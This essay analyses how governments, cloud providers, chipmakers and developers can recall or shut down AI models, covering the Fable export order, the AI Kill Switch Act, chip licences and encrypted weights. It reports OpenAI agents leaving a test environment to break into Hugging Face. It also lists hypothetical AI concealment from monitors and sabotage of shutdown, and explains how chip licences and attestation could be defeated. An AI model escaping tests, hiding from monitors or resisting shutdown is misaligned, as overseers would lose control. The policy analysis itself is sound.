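A patch would solve the problem if it was the jailbreak, but nothing Anthropic did could end the recall if the problem was the government's own defences. The four House members asked what criteria the department would use to lift the controls and who would decide.

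In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call". He said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk (S&P Global, 2026).

Anthropic objected to both the government's evidence and its process. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The company said these flaws were minor and already known, and that applying this standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a statute with clear and fair procedures.

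Anthropic later tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Three less capable models, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code that showed how to exploit a flaw. All eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it is specific enough for someone with Amazon's report to check. It also fits the government's decision to lift the controls after Anthropic had blocked one technique and made some promises, even though the company still maintained that nobody could make a model immune to jailbreaks. Either the danger was as narrow as Anthropic said, or officials accepted the remaining risk.

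Some of the evidence counts against the company. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the thezvi newsletter and strongly criticised the order, pointed out that the UK's AI Security Institute had already found a substantial jailbreak of Fable. The institute had also reported progress towards a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic said on 30 June that nobody had yet found one.

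### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to makers of computer chips and chipmaking equipment that sell to China. The letters usually concern particular buyers, but this one covered every foreign national.

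The letter relied on a regulation about military intelligence users in a specific set of countries, and on a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes using these powers for a worldwide requirement, regardless of purpose, as unprecedented. The House members also asked whether the department had followed the statute's consultation and public notice procedure. Kessler answered in July that such letters don't necessarily go through the review by other departments that licences do.

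The harder legal question is whether Anthropic exports anything when a customer abroad uses Fable. The customer receives an answer but not the weights. In opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the export control bureau said that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the law didn't already cover it.

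The government could reply that users can extract the technology from the model's answers through distillation. The Harvard essay doubts that this argument would work, because of how the rules treat a similar case. A skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet giving that version to a foreign national in the United States doesn't count as an export.

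Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the government's position at least plausible. Export law covers information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include some tools for cyberattacks, so it might cover some of the model's answers. But this argument supports blocking only the dangerous answers. To justify blocking every answer, including recipes and spreadsheets, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't separate the dangerous answers from the rest, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, however, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

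Legion LegalTech, a Californian customer that builds AI tools for lawyers and has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a judge to set the order aside (The Next Web, 2026). According to TechSpot, the company said every day without Fable was eroding its ability to survive. But the model had been on the market for only three days. The department lifted the controls a week after the lawsuit was filed.

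Doubts about the order's legality did not delay compliance. Anthropic disagreed with the order but would have faced criminal penalties for ignoring it, and it complied the same evening.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) in the House on 23 July 2026, six weeks after the order. The bill would create a power designed for AI. OpenAI had disclosed two days earlier that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Lieu also cited Mythos and Fable as reasons for the bill, according to Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026).

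A draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), dated 13 July, covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It applies to a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. It exempts personal, academic and non-commercial uses.

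Companies that meet these tests would have to be able to stop the system producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules within 90 days of the bill becoming law. It would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one ability or moving dependent services to an earlier version.

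The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Any of these would qualify:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
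- The system hides an ability, intention or action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Only the second requires harm. An agent that lied to its monitor about a trivial task could arguably trigger the third, although the Secretary's response would have to be proportionate.

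Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company itself would carry out the order and that officials would get no direct access to its servers. The company would also have to preserve the weights and operating records, notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then check this, inspecting the site if necessary. Companies would have to report covered incidents within 15 days whether or not an order followed.

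A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would have five days to reply, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court.

Defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. The higher fine would far exceed the revenue of a system that earns $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day. But a system that earned more than $7.3 billion a year would bring in more each day than the maximum fine, so the government would probably need the bill's other remedy, asking a court to order compliance.

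The bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to a leadership post, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

### What the bill would miss

Suppose a developer only publishes a model's weights, and thousands of companies run the model on their own machines. The bill wouldn't cover the developer, which doesn't provide a hosted service and may earn nothing from the model. A cloud company that hosted the same model and earned $500 million from it would be covered, and could switch off its own copy. Neither company could stop the copies on other people's machines. The department would have to consider how developers release their weights when it updated the bill's definitions, but a broader definition wouldn't enable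 anyone to stop those copies.

The bill may not cover the break-in at Hugging Face that prompted it. The break-in began during an internal OpenAI test and involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. The bill covers systems that a company offers to others, which leaves out the unreleased model. Its definition of an incident also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing".

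A government lawyer could argue that the second obstacle doesn't apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and the agents had left theirs. But "other structured testing" has no such limit, and OpenAI could argue that the agents were still working on the test when they attacked Hugging Face. The simplest remedy would be to exclude only events that stay inside the test environment and to cover models that a company uses internally.

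The bill probably wouldn't have authorised the order against Fable either. The Secretary can act only on an incident that has already occurred, and Amazon found the jailbreak while testing. Fable may also have failed the revenue test, because it came out in June 2026 and earned nothing in 2025. If the $500 million has to come from the model itself, every new model would be exempt until at least the following January. A court or the department might well read the test to include a company's earlier models, but Congress could easily make that explicit in the text.

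### Article 93 and the FRONTIER Act

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can also ask the provider to comply with its duties under the Act, or to take measures to reduce a systemic risk in the EU if an official evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about that risk. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.

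A provider that doesn't comply with the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is up to €600 million.

The Commission can use Article 93 before anyone has died or a shutdown has failed, and the article has no revenue threshold like the American bill's. It therefore suits dangers that an evaluation finds before they cause harm. It is less suited to an emergency that develops within hours, because the EU's AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. The Commission can make any commitments the provider offers in that dialogue binding instead of demanding withdrawal.

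A withdrawal under Article 93 applies to the EU market, so a developer could sort customers by location. This is easier than sorting by nationality because billing addresses and network connections roughly indicate location, although a determined user can disguise both.

Congress is also considering the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which contains its own suspension power. The bill, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, covers the oversight of advanced AI, but its sponsors have focused more on state regulation than on the suspension power. The version they introduced would stop states from imposing new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November, Trahan circulated an outline that would let stricter state laws stand, but no bill text had followed by 26 November.

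### Should governments have this power?

Lieu argues that a shutdown power is needed because AI systems now carry out financial transactions and may control transport, yet no law requires their developers to be able to turn them off. Another argument is economic. A developer loses revenue as soon as it withdraws a model, while much of the harm from leaving it running may fall on other people. In June, Sacks accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety in this way. Even if the accusation was unfair, every developer faces the temptation to keep a model running for the revenue.

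Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, doubts that a government could use a kill switch quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. He also told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that companies might do only what the law required and stop competing on safety. The Fable order is some evidence against his doubt about speed, because the government acted within about a day of Jassy's calls. It moved that fast partly by skipping the review in which other departments might have asked whether GPT-5.5 could do the same thing.

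Officials who order a withdrawal quickly have less time to check whether it is justified. A law can ease this conflict between speed and accuracy by making hasty orders short. For example, an emergency order could lapse after five days unless officials published their evidence or showed it to a judge. Under the Kill Switch Act, by contrast, the order continues if the Secretary doesn't reply to an appeal.

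The Fable case also gives some reason to fear abuse. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a security blacklist. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly planned no similar controls on other models with comparable abilities, and that the Defense Secretary publicly celebrated the order. Sacks denied any connection, and nobody outside the administration can establish its motive. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* asks whether the government now has a kill switch for every AI company whenever someone reports a vulnerability.

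Kessler's testimony won't have reassured them. The administration's main policy on new models, an executive order of 2 June, asks developers to voluntarily show each model to the government before release. When a congressman asked what would happen if the next company declined, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit a model's distribution.

The Kill Switch Act would improve on this by listing the triggers for an order, requiring a report to Congress after each one and providing for court review. But it wouldn't repeal the export control powers that Lutnick used, so an administration that found the new procedure inconvenient could try using them again.

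Disruption is the easiest harm to see. CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, argues that the June order hurt cybersecurity defenders because they were using the models to look for flaws. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the order. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Sen. Gillibrand's office, warns that customers may keep American models out of critical work if the government can suspend the models without notice, and that Chinese models would benefit.

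Governments can reduce this disruption by starting with milder steps. In the Fable case, for example, officials could have asked Anthropic to send all security-related requests to Opus 4.8 while they examined Amazon's report together. Defenders would still have lost their best tool, but someone using Fable to plan lessons or check a contract would hardly have noticed. This step would not have been enough if the jailbreak had unlocked the model's full hacking abilities, because it relied on classifiers whose ability to recognise such requests was in doubt.

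## Taking back computing power

Every model has to run on a machine, so whoever controls the machines can stop it whether or not its developer agrees. A company that rents out servers can switch them off. A chipmaker can disable chips it has sold only if it built in a way to do so before the sale.

### What a cloud provider can cut, and what it can see

A cloud provider can cut a customer's network connection or stop its machines, with the same effects as for a single agent. It can also disable the customer's account. The customer then can't start new servers or open stored files, although servers already running may continue until the provider stops them.

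The provider knows who pays the bill, how many machines and how much storage the customer uses, and roughly how much electricity the work takes. But it usually doesn't know what the work is. Sorting holiday photographs may produce much the same bill as sorting surveillance photographs. Contracts commonly forbid the provider to look, and customers can encrypt their files.

A customer that expects to be cut off can copy its data, programs and model weights to another provider, but it also needs spare machines there, which may be hard to find during a shortage.

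### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In August 2025 the Guardian and the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing Palestinians' intercepted phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The unit began doing this in 2022 because its own machines couldn't hold so many calls, according to *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025). By July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data.

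Microsoft started a review on 15 August. On 25 September it announced it was disabling some of the Israeli defence ministry's subscriptions, including certain cloud storage and AI services. Davies and Abraham (2025) reported in *Israel/OPT* that an Israeli defence unit had broken Microsoft's terms of service. Microsoft continued to provide cybersecurity services to Israel, according to Khaleej Times' *Microsoft disables services to Israel defence unit over mass surveillance of Palestinians* (2025).

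Microsoft (2025) said that it never opened the ministry's content during the review. It relied on its own financial statements, internal documents and messages, which contained evidence of the storage in the Netherlands and the use of AI services that supported parts of the Guardian's account. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation Follow Up* says that the law firm Covington later completed the investigation without changing its factual findings.

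A provider can therefore confirm a suspicion without reading a customer's files, but it might not form the suspicion on its own. The storage had gone on for about three years. In May 2025, after an earlier internal review, Microsoft said it believed it had kept its human rights commitments in Israel and Gaza. It learned what the stored data was from journalists with sources inside the unit.

Israeli military officials told local media that the unit had expected the suspension and backed up the data beforehand, and that the military therefore lost no operational capability. They had reason to play down the damage, but a backup is plausible because the review lasted 41 days. Copying all 11,500 terabytes in that time would require a connection of about 26 gigabits per second, which a large organisation could arrange.

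Microsoft could have prevented the copying by freezing the subscriptions on the first day. But it would have been acting only on a newspaper report, against a customer whose other work on the same accounts might have been legitimate. Berger urges providers to be extraordinarily cautious before cutting off a security agency's data, and warns that agencies may otherwise stop relying on private companies, especially foreign ones.

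### The Colossus 1 lease

SpaceX has so far only talked about taking its computers back. On 6 May 2026 it leased Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia chips. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, then wrote on X that the company reserved the right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity.

Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* didn't mention this condition. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, found it unclear whether the contract mentioned it. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, assumed that Musk would decide what counted as harm, and called this a new kind of supply risk for Anthropic.

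Both companies later sold shares to the public and had to describe the deal to investors. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared the two accounts:

| Date in 2026 | What the public learned about ending the lease |
|---|---|
| Early May | Nothing in the announcement; Musk claimed the right to reclaim the machines |
| 28 May | Musk described a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice on either side |
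| 12 June | SpaceX's prospectus allowed either side to give 90 days' notice after the first three months |
| 26 October | Anthropic's filing ruled out cancellation before January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under another, with 90 days' notice after that |

The deal had grown by October. Anthropic expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, up from $1.25 billion in June. It expected to pay as much as $120.5 billion in total by some point in 2029.

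None of the published termination terms mentions harm. SpaceX will be able to give notice without a reason, but the process is too slow for an emergency. If it gives notice as soon as it can, the first agreement will end in April 2027. An AI that began harming people in early December 2026 would keep those machines for about four months. SpaceX has not published the contracts themselves, which may contain a separate right to suspend service in an emergency.

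The notice period is a legal limit, and SpaceX could still physically cut the power within minutes and argue about damages afterwards. The loss of revenue is another deterrent. One customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter. But SpaceX told the US securities regulator that it could easily find other customers for the machines because they were scarce. That scarcity would also make it hard for Anthropic to replace the machines.

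That gives SpaceX a commercial use for the exit clause. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya suggested that SpaceX could give notice and offer the machines back at two or three times the price (Teslarati's *SpaceX's Anthropic deal has a catch, and Elon Musk just addressed it*). Musk replied that the clause works both ways, since Anthropic could leave if computing became cheap. In May he had said that SpaceX "might need it back at some point" but would give Anthropic a reasonable way out (Telegraph India's *Elon Musk says SpaceX signed six-month Colossus AI lease agreement with Anthropic*). In July he promised never to cut Anthropic off in a way that hurt it badly (Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Chief Elon Musk Says Anthropic Is ‘Clear AI Leader’*). By mid-November nobody had reported a cancellation notice.

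Even an immediate cut wouldn't stop Anthropic's model, Claude, because it also runs on chips from Amazon and Google. Anthropic's agreement with Amazon alone was due to supply nearly a gigawatt of new capacity by the end of 2026, about three times the size of Colossus 1. Anthropic has written software that spreads its work across the different kinds of chip, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. Customers would probably face slower service and lower usage limits until Anthropic found more machines.

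To stop Claude by cutting off its computing power, all the large suppliers would have to act at once. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have less freedom to do this than SpaceX will have in 2027. Their contracts with Anthropic mostly cannot be cancelled unless one side commits a serious breach and fails to correct it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026).

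### How a sold chip could be made to stop

Most work on controlling chips after they are sold comes from the US effort to keep advanced AI chips out of China. Smugglers often import the chips legally into a third country through a shell company, relabel them and ship them to China, and the shell company has disappeared by the time anyone asks about them.

Two reports from January 2024 set out much of the agenda. *Secure, Governable Chips*, from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposed building controls into chips, including operating licences that owners would have to renew. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, from the research organisation RAND, examined limits on which chips could work together, as well as similar licences.

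All these proposals need a chip that can prove its identity. The maker stores a secret key inside each chip and records the matching public key. To check a chip, a server sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key, and the server verifies the signature. The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old answer. With further measurements, the chip can also sign a statement about the software it is running, which is called attestation. Nvidia's recent chips already support it.

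A location check adds a stopwatch. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how a "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with its authenticated identity. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply takes time *t*, the chip can be no further away than

*d* = *c* × *t* / 2,

where *c* is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. Suppose the landmark is in Kuala Lumpur and the reply takes 10 milliseconds. The chip is within 1,500 kilometres, which rules out Shenzhen, some 2,500 kilometres away. An owner can delay the reply and make the chip seem further off, but can't make it seem closer. To fake a nearby chip, a smuggler would have to extract its secret key and put the key in another device near the landmark.

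A location check doesn't stop the chip from working. A renewable licence would, in the following way:

1. Before the sale, the maker gives the chip the licence issuer's public key and a clock or counter that the owner can't reset.
2. When the licence is about to expire, the chip sends the issuer a signed request containing a new random number.
3. The issuer checks that the registered owner still has the right to use the chip, and may also check its location.
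4. If everything is in order, the issuer signs a licence for that chip with a new expiry date.
5. The chip verifies the signature and carries on. If it has no valid licence when the old one expires, it stops or slows to a crawl.

Suppose a firm in Malaysia has 10,000 chips with 30-day licences, all renewed on 1 March. Smugglers steal the chips on 10 March. The issuer learns of the theft on 12 March and will refuse to renew the licences, but the chips keep working until 31 March. The smugglers have them running in another country on 13 March, so they can use them for 18 days.

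If nobody notices the theft until 10 April, the chips can renew over the internet on 31 March and work until 30 April. In general, stolen chips can run until the theft is noticed and for up to 30 days after that. Checking their location at each renewal removes the wait for someone to notice the theft, because the chips would fail the check on 31 March even if nobody had reported them missing.

Seven-day licences would shorten the remaining time but, as with short-lived tokens, the chips would stop sooner if the issuer broke down. They would also be inconvenient for data centres that keep their machines off the internet for security.

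An owner who wanted to keep a diverted chip running past its expiry date would have to defeat at least one part of this design. The owner could freeze or reset the clock. Installing software that skips the licence check would also work, but it requires a flaw in the chip's defences or the maker's signing key. The owner could also steal the issuer's key and sign new licences, bribe someone at the issuer, or open the chip in a laboratory and alter the circuit.

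These attacks differ greatly in how many chips each can unlock. If every chip has its own key, an attacker has to repeat the laboratory work 10,000 times to unlock 10,000 chips. That may still be profitable if unlocking a $30,000 chip costs $5,000. A software flaw or a stolen issuer's key is much worse, because it could unlock every chip of that type. The maker could fix the flaw with an update, but smugglers wouldn't install it.

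RAND proposes limiting the size of clusters by restricting the connections between chips. Developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results over very fast links. Each chip would open those links only to a fixed set of other chips whose identity it could verify. A buyer could use one set for smaller jobs, but couldn't link several sets together to train the largest models. This would restrict what diverted chips could do without switching them off. A determined buyer might get around the limit by dividing the work so that it needed only slow connections, though the work would take longer.

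### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia

Congress has so far pursued location checks rather than licences. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require chipmakers to track where their advanced processors are and tell the government if they suspect any have reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lets chipmakers choose among periodic inspections, certification by an American company that keeps secure control of the chips, and signals to a landmark server. A chipmaker might therefore comply for some buyers by sending an inspector occasionally. Signals are the hardest method to evade and the cheapest, according to assessments cited in Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

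The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026 (The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*). On 3 December, the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to its inclusion in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has done every year for half a century.

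The Act would let the authorities find a smuggled chip but not disable it. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who used to design chips, wants to go further. He told Reuters in 2025 that he would seek rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, and he now plans a bill for 2027 that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before going online.

Nvidia, which makes most of these chips, long opposed tracking. Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026) cites a Semafor report in which former staffers said Nvidia told congressional staff in 2025 that locating its chips would take entirely new technology, which smugglers could easily fool. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected in March 2026 that the requirements were untested and might be unworkable.

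Much of this was hard to reconcile with existing technology. Researchers had demonstrated location checks on Nvidia's H100 chips. In December 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a data-centre monitoring tool that can report which country a chip is in. Foster says that Nvidia's representatives told him privately that of course they could do what the bill required, though they never put it in writing. Nvidia didn't confirm his account.

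Nvidia publicly changed its position on 30 November 2026, three days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, faced a Senate committee. It said it would require some overseas cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence and would inspect customers' sites after delivery (CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*). The tool covered more than 100,000 chips at the time, less than half the number in Colossus 1 alone. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia named no penalty for customers who refuse.

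Even perfect chip tracking would miss a common practice in which some Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips in other countries' data centres, because the chips stay where they are supposed to be. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on such rentals in mid-November. For these rentals, the cloud provider has to know who its customer is, because a chip's location doesn't show who is using it.

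### Security holes, political misuse and lost sales

In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer wrote that building kill switches and backdoors into chips "would be a gift to hackers". This warning mostly doesn't apply to location checks, because they don't let anyone shut a chip down. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, adds that chips already report their temperature and power use, so reporting their location would be a small change. But it would let an intruder find out where the chips are, which some owners would rather keep secret.

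The warning applies more to licences, because an attacker could take the issuer offline. If it stayed offline for 30 days, every chip would stop, including those in hospitals and banks. A thief with the issuer's signing key could unlock chips that should have stopped, but couldn't use the key to stop a chip with a valid licence, because a licensed chip doesn't need to accept a command to switch off. Having several independent issuers would make such a shutdown much less likely, but would also give thieves more keys to steal.

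Governments could misuse a licence system without hacking anything. The Fable order showed that American officials can cut off a model worldwide by writing to one company. With chip licences, they could shut down a data centre in an allied country by telling the issuer not to renew its licence, perhaps during a trade dispute. Congress could reduce this risk by listing the permitted grounds for refusal and allowing a quick appeal. It could also let an issuer in the buyer's country renew the licence if the American one refused. That would reassure the buyer, but the recall would fail if the buyer's own government was behind the diversion.

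Buyers who fear any of this may choose chips from another country. Nvidia's sales to Chinese data centres are already close to zero, so the business at risk is mostly elsewhere. A legal requirement would bind all American chipmakers equally, so each should be less afraid of losing customers to the others, but it wouldn't protect them from Chinese competitors. Nvidia decided to impose tracking on some customers, which suggests that it considers the cost bearable, though it did so under heavy political pressure. A licence that can stop a chip would also be harder to sell than a tool that locates it.

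### Training takes thousands of chips, running takes a few

Control over computing power is strongest before a developer has trained a model. A common rule of thumb is that training takes 6 × *N* × *D* arithmetic operations, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. Running the model takes about 2 × *N* operations for each token it reads or writes.

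Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens needs 6 × 10²⁴ operations. An H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so 10,000 chips would take a little over 17 days. The smugglers in the licence example, with 18 days left, would have just enough time to finish.

Once they had the weights, they would need very little hardware to run the model. It takes up 100 gigabytes when stored at one byte per weight. Two H100s have 160 gigabytes of memory and can run a copy on roughly 1.4 kilowatts, about as much as an electric kettle uses. The 10,000 chips used for training draw 7 megawatts. The largest current models need more chips per copy, but running one still takes far fewer chips than training it.

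If the licences expired on 31 March, the smugglers could no longer train a successor on those chips or run thousands of copies at once. These losses would matter, especially to anyone who wants to deploy many agents. But the smugglers could keep the model running on two unlicensed chips bought second-hand, unless the weights were encrypted so that only approved chips could decrypt them.

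## Model weights that have left the developer's hands

The smugglers could keep using their model on two second-hand chips because they had its weights. Anyone who downloads a published model is in the same position, because every copy of the file works as well as the original. Copying the smugglers' 100-gigabyte model takes about 13 minutes over a one-gigabit connection. Nobody has to tell the developer about the copy, and the developer can't refuse requests to a copy that runs offline.

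Asking people to delete a model's weights doesn't help much, because anyone who keeps a copy can post it for everybody else. If a million people have downloaded a model and 99.9% of them delete it on request, a thousand still have it. Alibaba's Qwen models had been downloaded more than 700 million times by April 2026 (Fedasiuk, 2026, *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks*). Many of those must be repeat downloads by the same people and machines, but Alibaba could hardly trace even a small fraction of them.

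### Leaked and withdrawn models

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, which lets users fetch pieces of a file from one another, so there was no central server to shut down. Meta sent takedown notices to websites that helped people get the files, but within weeks programmers had the smaller versions running on laptops. Meta had screened the applicants, but this no longer limited access once one person passed the files on. In July Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

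A team at Microsoft released a model called WizardLM-2 in April 2024 and withdrew it about a day later, explaining that they had forgotten a required test for toxic output. Users had already copied the weights and soon posted them again.

Microsoft had a similar experience with VibeVoice, which turns text into long stretches of realistic speech. The project page, Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), gives the release date as 25 August 2025. On 4 September a programmer wrote on PyPI (2025), a public library of software, that Microsoft had deleted the larger version of the model earlier that day, and offered copies of the code and the weights. In a notice dated 5 September, Microsoft said it had removed the code because people had used the tool in ways that didn't match its stated purpose. By 6 September the PyPI page also announced unofficial code for training the model further. In its first notice,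 which the programmer reproduced, Microsoft promised to keep the project disabled until it was confident that such misuse was no longer possible, but it had no way to prevent misuse of the copies already available.

The most recent case is Mage-Flow, a small image generator that Microsoft released in July 2026, according to ComfyUI Wiki's *Mage-Flow* (2026). Microsoft later took down the official download pages, and 0dev's *Microsoft Removes Mage-Flow Models from Hugging Face* describes users sharing other copies and advising one another to back up the code. One of them posted an unaltered copy of the weights on Hugging Face, under the title *Mage-Flow*, so that researchers could still get them.

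Taking down the official page deters some users. Casual users may not bother to look for another copy, and a careful company won't install a file from a stranger who might have altered it. But it mostly deters people with harmless purposes, while a fraudster who wants to imitate somebody's voice needs to find only one working copy.

### What a licence adds

Developers usually publish weights under a licence, and some licences provide for a recall. Under Meta's Llama licence, Meta can end the agreement if a user breaks its terms, and the user must then delete the model and stop using it. Several of the OpenRAIL licences, which became well known through the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, go further and reserve the developer's right to restrict use that violates the licence, "remotely or otherwise". The weights are a file of numbers and contain nothing that would let the developer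 restrict their use, so the clause can only matter where people run the model through software that the developer can update.

Other licences give the developer even less power to take a model back. Microsoft released both VibeVoice and Mage-Flow under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and share the work as long as they keep the licence notice with it, and which has no termination clause. The maintainer of *vibevoice-models*, another copy of VibeVoice on Hugging Face, states that the licence on the released weights remains in force. That is probably right, and Microsoft would then have little basis for demanding that people take their copies down.

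A developer with a stricter licence can send takedown notices. US copyright law protects a website from liability for what its users post, provided it removes infringing files when the owner complains, so large American hosts tend to comply. Notices don't remove copies from private hard disks, and hosts in other countries may ignore them. It's also unsettled whether copyright covers weights, because a training program, rather than a person, sets the numbers. A claim for breach of contract doesn't depend on copyright, but it works only against people who accepted the licence, and someone who got the file from a stranger may not have accepted it.

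Revoking a licence does work when the user is an organisation with lawyers. Suppose Meta found that a Llama model gave dangerously wrong drug doses and ended a hospital chain's licence after the chain ignored Meta's usage rules. The hospitals would almost certainly delete the model, because they could be sued and their auditors would ask whether they had. A gang that used the same model to write fraudulent emails would carry on. Revoking licences is therefore a reasonable way to recall a defective model, but it does little to stop people who use a model to cause harm.

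### Encrypted weights and keys that expire

A developer that lends weights to one customer, without publishing them, can try to keep technical control. The method combines encryption with the attestation described for chips, in which a processor signs evidence of the software it is running. Suppose a developer lends a model to a bank that wants to run it in its own building:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the bank the encrypted file. The bank can copy it freely, but the file is useless without the key.
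2. When the bank's server starts, its processor measures the software that loads into a protected area of memory, which the rest of the machine can't read. It signs the result together with a random number from the developer.
3. The developer's key server checks the signature against the chipmaker's records. It also checks that the software is the approved version and that the bank's contract is still running.
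4. If everything is in order, it sends the key in a form that only the protected area can open.
5. The server decrypts the weights there and answers the bank's questions. After 24 hours the approved software erases the key and the weights from memory and asks for the key again.

To recall the model, the developer refuses the server's next request for the key. If the contract ends at noon and the server last received the key at 11:00, the bank can use the model until 11:00 the next day. Shorter periods speed up the recall, but as with short-lived tokens, the bank also loses the model sooner if the developer's key server breaks down.

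A bank that wanted to keep the model would have to get the key or the decrypted weights out of the protected area. It could look for a flaw in the approved software or forge the attestation to make an ordinary machine appear protected. It could also stop the software from detecting that the 24 hours were over, though that would keep only one server running.

Someone who extracts the weights from a single server, even once, can run them on any suitable hardware for good. Changing the key afterwards doesn't help, since the old key still opens the old file. With the renewable chip licences, by contrast, a smuggler who unlocks one chip in a laboratory has only one working chip.

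Recent research suggests that customers with physical access to a server could bypass the protections in its processor. In 2025 academic teams published a series of attacks on the protected areas in Intel's and AMD's server processors. One attack, TEE.fail, used equipment that cost less than $1,000, attached between the processor and its memory, to extract the secret keys that processors use to sign attestations. Anyone with such a key can make an unprotected machine pass the developer's check. Intel and AMD replied that they hadn't designed these protections to withstand physical attacks.

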